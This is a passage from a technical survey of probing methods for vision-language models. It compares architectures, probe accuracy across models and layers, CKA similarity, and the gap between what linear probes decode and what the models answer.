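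The later features still matter in Qwen3-VL when the main input is poor. On a task about the direction of stripes, conflicting later features switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was mildly blurred. The effect can also differ between sizes of the same design. Strong blur at every input lowered the accuracy of both the 8B and 32B models by 50 percentage points, and restoring sharp later features recovered 8 points in the 8B model and 48 in the 32B model. Du and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from the architecture what an input does in a trained model and have to test each one.

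InternVL3.5 splits a large picture into tiles, and its vision encoder processes each tile separately, so patches from different tiles first exchange information in the language model. When Theodoridis and colleagues probed InternVL3.5 for the presence of distant objects, accuracy fell in the last encoder layers and recovered after the first few language-model layers, possibly because of the tiling. Early language-model layers in InternVL may therefore combine information from across the picture, which the encoder has already done in LLaVA. The driving images produced eight tiles and a thumbnail of the whole scene. If the thumbnail comes last, the "last image token" corresponds to one corner of the thumbnail.

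### Who can attend to what

Gemma 3 lets all tokens of an image attend to one another. Google's *Gemma explained* notes that the model uses this two-way attention only for images, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows them. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes an earlier Google model whose image tokens can attend to the question. A probe on averaged image tokens could therefore learn whether a picture matches the question in PaliGemma but would stay near chance in Gemma 3, even if both models recognised the picture equally well.

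Gemma 3 also limits how far back tokens can attend in most layers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes five local layers, each with a 1,024-token window, for every global layer. Counting from 1, the global layers are 6, 12, 18 and so on. One image takes 256 tokens, so a short prompt with one image fits in the window. But an option called Pan and Scan cuts wide or detailed images into several crops, and an image with five views takes 1,280 tokens. The last token can then attend to the first view only at the global layers, so a probe for something in that view might improve only every six layers.

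The sliding window causes more trouble in Gemma 4, where an image can take about 1,080 tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) points out that text after such an image cannot attend to text before the image in the sliding-window layers. Putting the question before the image would let the image tokens use it, but the last token could not attend to the question in those layers.

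Qwen3.5 goes further and replaces most of its attention layers. In each block of four layers, three are Gated DeltaNet layers and the fourth uses full attention, so the 2B model has 18 of one and 6 of the other, by the count in *dQwen3.5* (2026). A Gated DeltaNet layer moves through the prompt from left to right and keeps one matrix S of fixed size, which it updates at every position t:

S(t) = α · S(t−1) · (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ, output = S(t) · q

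Here k, v and q are vectors computed from the current token, and I is the identity matrix. The factor α shrinks everything stored so far, and β sets how strongly the new value v replaces the value stored under the key k. At the last token, the layer reads from this matrix and cannot go back to individual patches. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the method, acknowledges that a fixed-size state makes retrieval hard. Small details of an image early in the prompt are therefore likely to be lost. These layers also have no attention weights, as *TokenGate* (2026) notes, so attention knockouts cannot be applied to them.

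This may be relevant to a result from Tang and colleagues, whose probes for the answer Qwen3.5-2B chose jumped in accuracy at layer 16. They seem to count layers from 1, since they call the last of the model's 24 layers "layer 24". Layer 16 would then be one of the six full-attention layers. The match could be a coincidence, since one layer in four uses full attention. Three models with full attention in every layer had similar jumps. Probing inside layer 16, before and after its feed-forward network, would show whether attention was responsible.

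### Width, depth and resolution

Models also differ in their dimensions. The table takes these from *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) for Gemma 3, *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) for Qwen3.5, and *dQwen3.5* and Theodoridis and colleagues for Qwen3-VL. The last column gives the number of weights in a probe that tells 40 dog breeds apart.

| Model | Layers | Width | Relative depth of layer 16 | Probe weights |
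|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.50 | 163,840 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 0.47 | 102,400 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 2,048 | 0.57 | 81,920 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.67 | 81,920 |

For a yes/no label, the probe has 4,097 parameters in LLaVA-1.5 and 2,049 in Qwen3.5-2B, so the LLaVA-1.5 probe can memorise more. If 6,000 training photographs were labelled at random, the LLaVA-1.5 probe could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, while the Qwen3.5-2B probe could fit almost none. Equal training accuracies would therefore mean different things for the two models, and their probes may need different regularisation penalties.

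Width can also be a real advantage. Suppose each coordinate carries independent evidence, with the two class means 0.05 standard deviations apart. The best probe would then be 87% accurate with 2,048 coordinates and 95% accurate with 4,096. To test whether width explains a gap between models, the researcher can multiply the wider vectors by a random matrix to reduce them to 2,048 coordinates. In this example, accuracy would fall to about 87%. If the wider model kept its lead after the reduction, the lead would have to come from something other than width.

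Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, corrects for models having different numbers of layers. It works well for the jumps that Tang and colleagues found, which came at similar relative depths in all four models, at layer 16 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B (0.67) and layer 25 of 36 in the other three (0.69). It works less well for Palacios and colleagues' probes for the correct answer, whose accuracy levelled off at about 0.4 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.5 in InternVL2-8B and 0.6 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B.

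Their interventions suggest one reason. In LLaVA-1.5, the same layers processed the image tokens and passed image information to the text. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 needed layers 6 to 12 to process the image tokens, but blocking the text from attending to the image in those layers did no harm. At the same relative depth, one model may already be passing image information to the text while the other is still processing the image tokens. Relative depth also counts a Gated DeltaNet layer and a full-attention layer as equal steps.

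Differences in image resolution can affect how probe accuracy compares across models. In Theodoridis and colleagues' images, which measure 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a pedestrian 30 metres away fills a box of 49 by 92 pixels. After LLaVA-1.5 resizes the image, that box covers about 2.2 image tokens. Gemma 3 squeezes the image into a square of 896 by 896 pixels and pools 4,096 patches into 256 tokens, so the box covers about 0.6 of a token. Qwen3-VL can process the image at full size, with one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the box covers about 4.4 tokens. For this reason alone, a probe could find pedestrians more easily in Qwen3-VL.

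The tokenizer and the chat template determine which token comes last. Gemma 3's template opens the answer with a turn marker, the word "model" and a line break, while LLaVA-1.5's opens it with "ASSISTANT:". Both models predict the first word of the answer at the last token, but they may spread the computation differently over the tokens just before it.

The amount of training data differs by orders of magnitude between models. The original LLaVA's training started with 595,000 image–caption pairs, whereas the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a stage that trained every component on about a trillion tokens. If probes for pedestrians are more accurate on Qwen3-VL than on LLaVA, this may simply be because Qwen3-VL was trained on far more street scenes.

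### Yu and Lee's three models

Yu and Lee repeated their breed-probe experiment on LLaVA-NeXT (with LLaMA-3-8B as its language model) and Qwen2-VL-7B, using the same three changes to the question.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Image tokens | 576 | About four times as many | Varies with resolution |
| Rewording starts to lower accuracy | Layer 5 | Middle layers | Layer 2 |
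| Accuracy with 1/0 answers rises or peaks | Layers 12–15 | Layers 10–15 | Layers 10–20 |

In Qwen2-VL, accuracy on reworded questions stayed low through layer 10 and returned to the original question's level in layers 21 to 28, while accuracy on negated questions stayed low. Yu and Lee interpret this as the same four stages, with fewer layers for grounding and more for reasoning.

LLaVA-NeXT differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its image tokens, its instruction data and the text its base model was trained on, yet the two models' probe accuracy curves look much the same. The paper infers that these factors don't matter much. Qwen2-VL's curves look different, and its base model comes from another family, so the paper concludes that the base model's architecture determines how many layers each stage takes up.

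Three models are too few to attribute the difference in curves to architecture. Even if the curves varied for unrelated reasons, Qwen2-VL would be the odd one out one time in three. It also differs from both LLaVA models in many ways, including depth, width, tokenizer, chat template, vision encoder and the scale of its training on images. The similarity of the two LLaVA models shows that the changes between them had little effect, but not that the larger changes in resolution and training data in Qwen2-VL would also have had little effect.

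The architectures are also more alike than Yu and Lee suggest when they call Qwen "an entirely different transformer design". Qwen's developers started from LLaMA's design, and both families use the same type of normalisation, rotary position encoding and gated feed-forward networks. They differ in details such as bias terms in attention. It would be reasonable to group LLaMA-3-8B with Qwen2-7B by architecture, since they share some features that LLaVA-1.5's base model lacks, such as a vocabulary of more than 100,000 entries and attention heads that share keys and values.

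The difference in depth alone does not explain the result. LLaVA-1.5's layers 12 to 15 correspond to roughly layers 10 to 13 in a 28-layer model, but Qwen2-VL's accuracy kept rising to layer 20. However, a fixed probe's accuracy at each layer partly reflects how far a new wording shifts the last-token vector. A different template or tokenizer could change that shift without changing what each layer does.

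Other results suggest that the base model may matter. The three models in which Tang and colleagues found a jump at layer 25 of 36 (InternVL3.5-4B, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Molmo2-8B) have different developers and training data, but all use language models from the Qwen3 family. That family shares both its training text and its architecture, so the match doesn't show which of the two is responsible. To separate them, someone would have to train two base models with different architectures on the same text, then give both the same encoder, projector and image data. This is expensive with 7 billion parameters but feasible for small models.

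### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Theodoridis and colleagues held the original language model constant across three of their models. Ovis2.5-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B all started from Qwen3-1.7B but have different encoders and projectors. The projectors range from 12.6 million parameters in InternVL3.5 to 436 million in Ovis2.5, whose projector turns each patch into a weighted mixture of learned "visual words". The probe accuracy curves inside the language model were broadly similar, including the jumps in the middle layers. The clearest differences were in the encoders and projectors. Ovis2.5's encoder did best throughout, and InternVL3.5's projector lost much of the information about which way an object was facing.

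Probes of one model, VST, showed much the same pattern after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. The two versions differ by only one stage of training, but the probed vectors included the average of the image tokens, so a change confined to the last token could be harder to notice.

A VLM and the text model it was built from are an even closer pair, because they can share depth, width and tokenizer. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) used such pairs in *A Failure of Imagination* to test whether learning from images changes how a model represents text. They compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral NeMo with Pixtral. The input was Python code that draws rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order. The shapes are hard to count from the coordinates in the code, though they are easy to count in the finished picture.

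Linear probes were trained at six layers of each model to predict how many rectangles, from 0 to 8, a scene's code would draw. The 12,000 scenes were split 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. The same probes trained on a language model with random weights served as a control. Probes on both the VLM and the text model in each pair beat this control, but those on the VLMs did about as well as those on the text models. The VLMs were also no better than the text models at answering from the code, although they did well when given the picture.

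In a second test that did not use counts, Singh and colleagues learned two linear maps, one from the code's vectors and one from the vectors that DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, produced for the finished pictures. They then checked how often the right picture was the closest match among 256. The VLMs and text models again did about equally well, as they did with captions of ordinary photographs.

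When probes find no difference, they may have been unable to detect one. Singh and colleagues have some evidence that their probes could. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce, from the code alone, the last-token states that the original computed from the picture. Probes on the copy were more accurate after this training, though Singh and colleagues note that extra training on the same kind of scene may raise accuracy by itself.

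These probes all averaged activations over the code's tokens, so they could have missed a change at the last token. The input was also text only. A text model has no image pathway, so comparing it with a VLM can't show how training changed the processing of images.

Palacios and colleagues addressed that question by comparing models before and after visual instruction tuning. They gave each model questions about images, and the same questions with a caption in place of the image, and collected the last-token vectors. Their measure, information imbalance, takes each question's nearest neighbour among the image-based vectors and looks up that neighbour's rank among the caption-based ones:

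Δ = (2/N²) · Σ rᵢ

where N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the rank for question i. With 1,000 questions, an average rank of 500, as expected by chance, gives Δ = 1, and an average rank of 50 gives 0.1. Swapping the two sets of vectors can give a different value, which shows whether one set predicts the other better than the reverse.

Tuning lowered the imbalance most in the middle layers. Afterwards, the two kinds of input matched best around layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 in InternVL2-8B and 16 to 22 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In a separate experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, tuning only layers 6 to 16 kept 98.9% of the performance of full tuning, while tuning all the other layers kept 93.7%.

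They infer that tuning brings image information into layers where the text model already formed abstract features. If so, the base model influences where a last-token probe starts to succeed, as Yu and Lee suggest. But the influence would come from what the base model had learned, so two models with the same architecture could have different profiles.

### Measuring similarity with CKA

A more common measure of similarity is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. The researcher runs the same images through both models and puts the vectors into two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image. After subtracting each column's mean,

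CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. In effect, CKA asks whether images that are similar in one model are similar in the other, so the models can have different widths. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set of vectors makes no difference.

CKA can disagree with probes in both directions because it mostly reflects the features that vary most, which may not include the property being probed. For example, suppose four pictures show a dog on grass, a dog on a sofa, a cat on grass and a cat on a sofa. Model A encodes the animal as ±3 and the background as ±1, while model B encodes the animal as ±1 and the background as ±3. Linear probes can read both properties perfectly from either model, but the two models' CKA is only 0.22. Model C encodes the animal as ±3 and does not encode the background.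 Its CKA with model A is 0.99, although a probe for the background would be at chance on model C.

Small samples also inflate CKA. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates, CKA is about 0.98 with 100 images and still 0.29 with 10,000. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mainly in fewer directions, but a raw value means little without a baseline. One baseline is the CKA computed after shuffling the rows of one matrix so that the images no longer correspond.

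Palacios and colleagues found similar trends with CKA and with information imbalance. But because CKA is symmetric, it could not show that the caption-based vectors in the later layers were more informative than the image-based ones.

### Why a probe cannot simply move to another model

A probe trained on LLaVA-1.5 has 4,096 weights, so it cannot be applied to a model with 2,048-dimensional activations. Equal widths don't help much, because individual coordinates have no shared meaning across models. Training might put "dog" along one direction in one model and an unrelated direction in another. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 away from zero, so a transferred probe would usually do no better than guessing.

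To move the probe, the researcher first has to learn a mapping between the models. Both process the same unlabelled images, and ridge regression finds a matrix M and a constant vector c such that

h(LLaVA) ≈ M · h(Qwen) + c

The original probe can then score the mapped vector, which is equivalent to applying the weights Mᵀw to Qwen's original vector. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3.5-2B, M contains about 8.4 million numbers, so fitting it requires a strong regularization penalty or many images. The images used to fit M should not include any of the probe's test images.

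If a probe transfers successfully, a general linear mapping can connect the two models' representations of the property. A failed transfer is harder to interpret because the regression used to fit the mapping concentrates on the directions that vary most, and may lose a property that varies little even if both models represent it. Training a new probe on the second model can show whether the property is decodable there.

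A VLM and its parent text model are an exception because training on images starts from the parent's weights, so the two begin with the same coordinates. A probe trained on the parent's text vectors may still work on the VLM's, and the drop in accuracy gives a rough idea of how far training has moved the vectors.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Decide which difference is under test, such as the encoder or the stage of training, and choose models that share as much of the rest as possible. To compare two designs in general, use several models of each. With four of each, all four of one design would beat all four of the other by luck only about 3% of the time, counting both directions.

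2. Give every model the same images, and check what remains after cropping and resizing. Run the comparison once at a resolution that all the models can preserve and once at each model's usual setting. A gap that appears only in the second run probably comes from resolution.

3. Use the same question in each model's own chat template, with the image before the question. Check that the top prediction at each model's last token is a plausible answer. Choose versions that answer without writing out their reasoning first.

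4. Save the residual stream after every layer, before the final normalisation. Record the type of each layer and the layers at which image features enter, so that a jump in accuracy can be checked against them.

5. Fit all the probes on the same split, with standardised vectors, and give each model the same number of settings to try. Choose the penalty and the layer on the validation images, separately for each model. Repeat the analysis with all vectors randomly projected to the width of the narrowest model.

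6. Run the baselines on each model, including random weights and prompts without images. A lead of five points means little if the same model also leads by five points with random weights.

7. Compare the models image by image. Suppose one probe gets 92% of 1,000 test photographs right and the other 90%. If they disagree on 60, split 40 to 20, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time between equally good probes. If they disagree on 180, split 100 to 80, it would arise about 15% of the time.

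8. Plot the full layer profiles against relative depth, and also line them up by a measured event, such as the layer at which accuracy first gets halfway from chance to its peak. If two models differ on the first plot and agree on the second, they may go through the same changes at different depths.

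## When the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong

Besides comparing one model's probes with another's, a researcher can compare a probe with the model's own answers to the same questions. The usual measure is the gap:

gap = highest probe accuracy at any layer − response accuracy

Probes are often much more accurate than the model's own answers. The probe works under easier conditions than the model, and some of those conditions can produce a gap by themselves. Researchers usually attribute the gap instead to information about the image that is present in the model's activations but not reflected in its answer. If they are right, many visual errors call for changes to the language model rather than a better vision encoder.

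### How large the gap can be

Some of the largest gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's come from image classification. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B what type of object each ImageNet photograph showed. The model's answer contained the right class name for 22.8% of the photographs. A linear probe on the last token in the final layer picked the right class, out of 1,000, for 76.9%. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the model scored 5.9% and the probe 94.5%.

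*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on six tasks that depend on visual detail, such as judging depth or matching points between pictures. The VLMs often performed near chance, although a direct readout of their vision encoders did well. Probes on the visual representations at every layer of the VLM did about as well as the encoder, so the information was not lost as it passed through the model.

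For documents, Kawasaki and colleagues added "If yes, answer 1; if no, answer 0" to each yes/no question, then searched the reply for "0", "1", "yes" or "no". The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, with the gap in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Task | Best probe | Model's answers | Gap | Minimum share of wrong answers where the probe was right |
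|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | 92.8% | 68.0% | 24.8 | 77% |
| Word recognition | 79.8% | 54.4% | 25.4 | 56% |
| Page structure | 92.9% | 66.5% | 26.4 | 79% |
| Charts | 70.5% | 63.3% | 7.1 | 19% |

The gap compares two averages, but the claim is about individual images, so the last column gives the minimum share of the model's errors that the probe must get right. On visual attributes, the model gets 32.0% of the questions wrong and the probe gets 7.2% wrong. Even if all the probe's errors fell on questions that the model also got wrong, the probe would still be right on 77% of the model's errors (24.8 of the 32.0 percentage points). For charts the minimum is only 19%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. Saving both predictions for every image would give the actual overlap.

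### Fine-tuning on the same tasks

Kawasaki and colleagues then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 32B on each task. They split the language model into lower (0–12), middle (13–43) and upper (44–63) layers at the two layers where last-token accuracy had risen most. In every version, they froze the vision encoder and projector but left the unembedding matrix trainable. Each version trained for ten epochs. In the two-step versions, they trained one group of layers for the first five epochs and another for the last five.

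The table gives response accuracy in per cent, followed by the remaining gap in brackets.

| Layers trained | Visual attributes | Word recognition | Page structure | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 (24.8) | 54.4 (25.4) | 66.5 (26.4) | 63.3 (7.1) |
| All | 92.3 (4.3) | 68.1 (16.3) | 83.4 (9.5) | 66.5 (5.6) |
| Lower | 65.8 (27.4) | 58.3 (23.9) | 65.9 (27.0) | 65.5 (6.9) |
| Middle | 93.2 (3.2) | 70.0 (14.4) | 82.9 (10.3) | 66.4 (5.7) |
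| Upper | 68.6 (24.5) | 54.4 (25.5) | 67.7 (25.4) | 63.3 (7.0) |
| Lower and middle together | 90.5 (5.7) | 74.7 (10.0) | 85.0 (8.0) | 66.7 (5.9) |
| Middle, then lower | 95.6 (2.5) | 73.3 (12.6) | 82.1 (11.0) | 67.9 (6.0) |
| Lower, then middle | 76.6 (19.6) | 71.0 (15.1) | 88.3 (5.0) | 70.3 (4.2) |
| Upper, then middle | 88.5 (9.7) | 64.8 (21.3) | 68.6 (24.8) | 68.5 (5.2) |

Training all layers removed most of the gap for visual attributes but left a gap of 16.3 points in word recognition. For every task, training some subset of layers that included the middle ones worked better than training all of them, and the best two-step versions did so with about a third of the parameter updates. On DocVQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions about documents, the score rose only slightly, from 0.938 to 0.947 with all layers and to 0.949 with the middle and upper layers, which took 38 minutes to train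 instead of 61.

Training only the middle layers did better than training all layers on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two, and the best version differs from task to task. Kawasaki and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that training intermediate layers consistently beats training all of them. The comparison also favours partial training, because it takes the best of nine partial versions by test accuracy but has only one full version.

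The row for the upper layers is the most puzzling. If a linear probe can recover the answer from the last token, the 20 layers above it and the unembedding matrix should be able to learn the same readout. Yet training them raised accuracy on visual attributes by only 0.6 points. The training may have been too short. Ten passes over 100,000 examples in batches of 2,048 amount to about 490 updates, and the learning rate was only 0.000001. The two-step results also suggest that training was unfinished. On page structure, five passes on the middle layers followed by five on the upper layers gave 83.2%, while the reverse order gave 68.6%. The remaining gaps are therefore weak evidence that the model would still fail to use the represented information in its answers after longer training.

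Fine-tuning also improved the probes. When all layers were trained, the best probe's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.6% on visual attributes and from 79.8% to 84.4% on word recognition. The training must therefore have made the existing signal easier to read, as well as connecting it to the output.

A related experiment on diagrams has the same ambiguity. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, fine-tuning only the language model raised accuracy on every property tested. Since the vision encoder was frozen, the paper infers that the language model had learned to use signals that were already there. Training both the language model and the encoder gave better results for properties whose signals were weak in the encoder.

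### Sorting individual errors

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often the evidence was present when a model answered wrongly. They used 6,074 photographs in which annotators had outlined objects and labelled their attributes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for an object's colour, material or shape and listed the possible answers in random order.

The VELens probe reads the image tokens rather than the last token. Suppose the right answer is "red". At every layer, VELens applies the unembedding matrix to each image token inside the object's outline and computes the share of rival colours that score below "red". It averages these shares over the object to get one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to classify the evidence for "red" as present or absent. A second probe uses attention from the object's name to its region to detect whether the model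 has located the object. An error counts as unused evidence only if both probes are positive.

The combination had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. On the attributes alone, ordinary linear probes on the average vector inside the outline came close to VELens, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for VELens. These probes need a separate classifier for every colour, whereas one version of VELens also works for colours it was not trained on.

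Both probes were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for false positives, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with evidence present, m the share in which the probes find no evidence, and f the rate of false positives when evidence is absent. The errors without evidence make up 1 − μ of the total, and the probes miss a share 1 − f of those. This cannot exceed all the misses, so

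(1 − μ)(1 − f) ≤ m, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m / (1 − f)

Nobody can measure f directly because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and assumed that the probes would find evidence at least as often in these noisy images as in errors that lack it. For LLaVA, m is 0.156, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that the probes still found evidence in about 31% of the noisy images.

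The bound depends heavily on that assumption. It would fall to 69% if f were 0.5 instead of 0.31, and to 48% if f were 0.7. Natural errors could have a higher f than noisy images. Noise destroys the object's appearance, but an image that the model gets wrong without added noise might still contain misleading cues, such as a colour typical of that kind of object. Images with a blurred background also give an upper bound, but it is not very informative because blurring raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

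Some errors may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged fine-grained labels to reduce the number of possible answers, so "beige" became "white" and "octagonal" became "triangular". If a VLM calls an octagonal sign "round", its answer is wrong, but the official answer, "triangular", is wrong too. The probe was trained on the merged labels, whereas the VLM had to answer without their definitions.

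They also increased attention from the text to the object's image tokens by multiplying the unnormalised attention weights by about 7.4 at every layer. This made 4.7% of previously correct answers wrong, but it corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of those without. The difference supports the diagnosis, though the model may already have been closer to the right answer in the cases with detected evidence, and three quarters of those errors remained. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also improved answers without training, by highlighting the image regions that the deep layers already attended to.

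These results show at most that the evidence was at the image positions. It may never have reached the last token. A last-token probe on the same errors would help locate the failure. If it fails where the image-token probe succeeds, the information was probably lost before reaching the last token. If both succeed, the problem is more likely in how the model forms its answer.

### Medical images

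In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced diagnostic information through 14 medical VLMs, using breast ultrasounds, CT scans of patients with and without COVID-19, and chest X-rays of children. They trained two-layer MLP probes at every layer of the vision encoder, projector and language model, before and after fine-tuning each VLM on the diagnosis.

The models' final answers were sometimes less accurate than the last-layer probe and occasionally more accurate. Zhu and colleagues regard this mismatch as one of four ways the models fail, because training a model to write fluent text does not ensure that it maps its representations onto fixed categories.

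Their figures point at least as strongly to the vision encoder. For two of the models, they compared the fine-tuned VLM's answers with those of a probe on the encoder's output and an encoder trained directly as a classifier.

| Model and images | Fine-tuned VLM's answers | Probe on encoder | Encoder trained as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, ultrasound | 86.0% | 84.7% | 89.3% |
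| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, CT | 81.3% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| ShizhenGPT-7B-VL, X-ray | 73.7% | 74.5% | 88.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, ultrasound | 89.3% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, CT | 83.7% | 81.3% | 89.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, X-ray | 70.0% | 69.9% | 85.2% |

The model's answers scored higher than the probe in five of the six rows. The ultrasound scores move in steps of about 0.67 points, which implies roughly 150 test images, so some of these differences amount to only a few images. On X-rays, training the encoder directly raised the score about 15 points above both the probe's and the VLM's. The pixels contained information that the VLM's encoder did not provide in a usable form, so a better readout in the language model could not easily have recovered it.

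Zhu and colleagues also compared probes on the averaged image tokens, which they call a measure of comprehension, with probes on the last input token, which they call a measure of utilisation. In Lingshu-7B and Lingshu-32B, the last-token probes usually did worse in the early layers and caught up in the middle to deep layers. "Utilisation" is a misleading name, because a probe alone cannot show that the model uses the information.

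### A decoder trained on text

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) explains the gap with an idea from communication theory. A mismatched decoder is designed for one source but receives another. A language model learns to predict words from hidden states produced by text, so when it receives states produced by an image or a recording, it may be unable to extract information that a newly trained probe can read.

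Billa defines the loss as

accessibility gap = I(Z; S) − GMI

where Z is the hidden state, S is the property in question, and GMI (generalised mutual information) is the amount of information that the model's fixed scoring rule can extract. A linear probe can choose new weights for each property, while the model has to use the weights it already has. Billa proves that the extractable information can fall as the non-text states move away from the text states, and that the possible loss is larger if the model's scores are more sensitive to such shifts.

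The vision experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and two versions of the VLM Prismatic that differ only in their encoders. One uses SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, and the other uses DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Billa removed the directions in which the projector's output varied much more than text does. In the DINOv2 version, these directions accounted for 71% of the variation, and removing them lowered the model's prediction loss by 11.1%. In the SigLIP version, removing them changed the loss by less than 1%. Directions unfamiliar from text apparently act like noise on the language model. But part of the improvement may have a simpler cause, because removing the same number of random directions from the DINOv2 version also lowered the loss, by 5.1%.

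The theory's measure of mismatch ranks the two Prismatic models in the wrong order. It is 53.7 for the SigLIP version and 20.2 for the DINOv2 version, although probes for visual properties improved more through the language model in the SigLIP version. Billa attributes the higher value to a more responsive language model in the SigLIP version. Effects in vision were also small overall, with most probe accuracies flat or slightly higher after the language model.

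The most striking result comes from Ultravox, a model that answers spoken questions. It identified which of six emotions a speaker expressed only 17.3% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while a linear probe on its final layer reached 55.7%. After the language model was fine-tuned on emotion labels, its answers reached 61.8% and the probe 63.2%, so the gap shrank from 38.4 points to 1.4. This fits Billa's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that, before fine-tuning, only the probe had been trained on emotion labels.

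If the mismatch account is right, gaps should be larger for things that text rarely describes. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports a much larger gap for things without a name in tasks that require matching objects, shapes or faces between pictures, even when the internal features were good enough for the task. In Zhang, Unell and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified 82.7% of photographs from ImageNet classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data, and 3.0% from classes that occurred fewer than 10 times. Its vision encoder's accuracy did not depend on these frequencies.

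But the language model does not always need fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned only LLaVA's projector on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 85.7%. The language model was frozen, so it could already produce the right names once the projector supplied the image features in a suitable form. For the vision-centric tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*, however, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or projector. Which component is best to fine-tune probably depends on whether the model already has a word for what it has to report.

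### The probe's labels

At the final layer, the model's choice between "1" and "0" is a linear readout, just like the probe. The gap between them therefore reflects a difference in weights: the probe's were fitted to the same kind of labels the test uses, while the model's were fixed before the test existed.

Kawasaki and colleagues trained their probes on up to 100,000 labelled examples for each task, while the model received only an instruction. A probe can learn from these examples conventions that the question leaves open, such as whether a short bold line counts as a title or as text. It can also learn to combine weak cues in a way the model never learned. In both cases, part of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's comes from what the probe learned in training, not from an ability the model already had.

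One check is few-shot prompting, which puts labelled examples into the prompt before the test question. If accuracy rises sharply, the model lacked information about the task. If accuracy doesn't improve, the result is less informative, because some VLMs learn poorly from examples in the prompt. Context length also limits the number of examples. At 576 tokens per image, a context of 4,096 tokens holds at most seven images. The examples change the last-token vector, so the researcher has to refit the probe for the longer prompt. None of the experiments described here measures how much of the gap few-shot prompting would close.

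A researcher can more easily limit the probe by training it on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and noting where its accuracy overtakes the model's. A probe that overtakes the model after 20 examples is stronger evidence of unused information than one that needs 50,000. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (Mitra, 2025) shows that classifiers built on a VLM's internal features can work from few examples and improve with more.

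Results in *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that the choice of data and probe matters a great deal. On photographs of dog breeds, linear probes reached 91.9% accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder and 88.7% on its projector, but only 25.9% on the language model's output. The model's own answers reached 19.9%. On bird species, the answers were slightly more accurate than the probe on the output (34.6% against 34.1%). Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the language model loses the information, whereas Zhang and colleagues found most of it in the last layer. The two studies differ in their images, prompts and the tokens they probed. ImageNet also provides about 1,280 training photographs per class, far more than the usual dog or bird datasets, which gives a probe a better chance of finding a faint signal.

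The most direct way to remove the probe's advantage is to fine-tune the model on the same labels. After fine-tuning, the gap between probe and response accuracy disappeared or nearly disappeared in the ImageNet and speech experiments, and it shrank by different amounts across tasks in the document experiments. The probe's labels therefore matter, but it is unclear how. Fine-tuning may connect the output to information that was already in the vector, or it may teach the model to extract new information from the image. Probing the vectors from before and after fine-tuning with the same probe design helps to distinguish these explanations. If response accuracy rises to the old probe's accuracy and probe accuracy stays the same, the first explanation is more likely.

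### The choice of questions

Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen2.5-VL 3B had got wrong. This filter probably lowers the accuracy of the 32B model's answers more than that of its probes, because the two models belong to one family and are likely to share mistakes. For word recognition, the misspellings in the questions came from the 3B model's misreadings.

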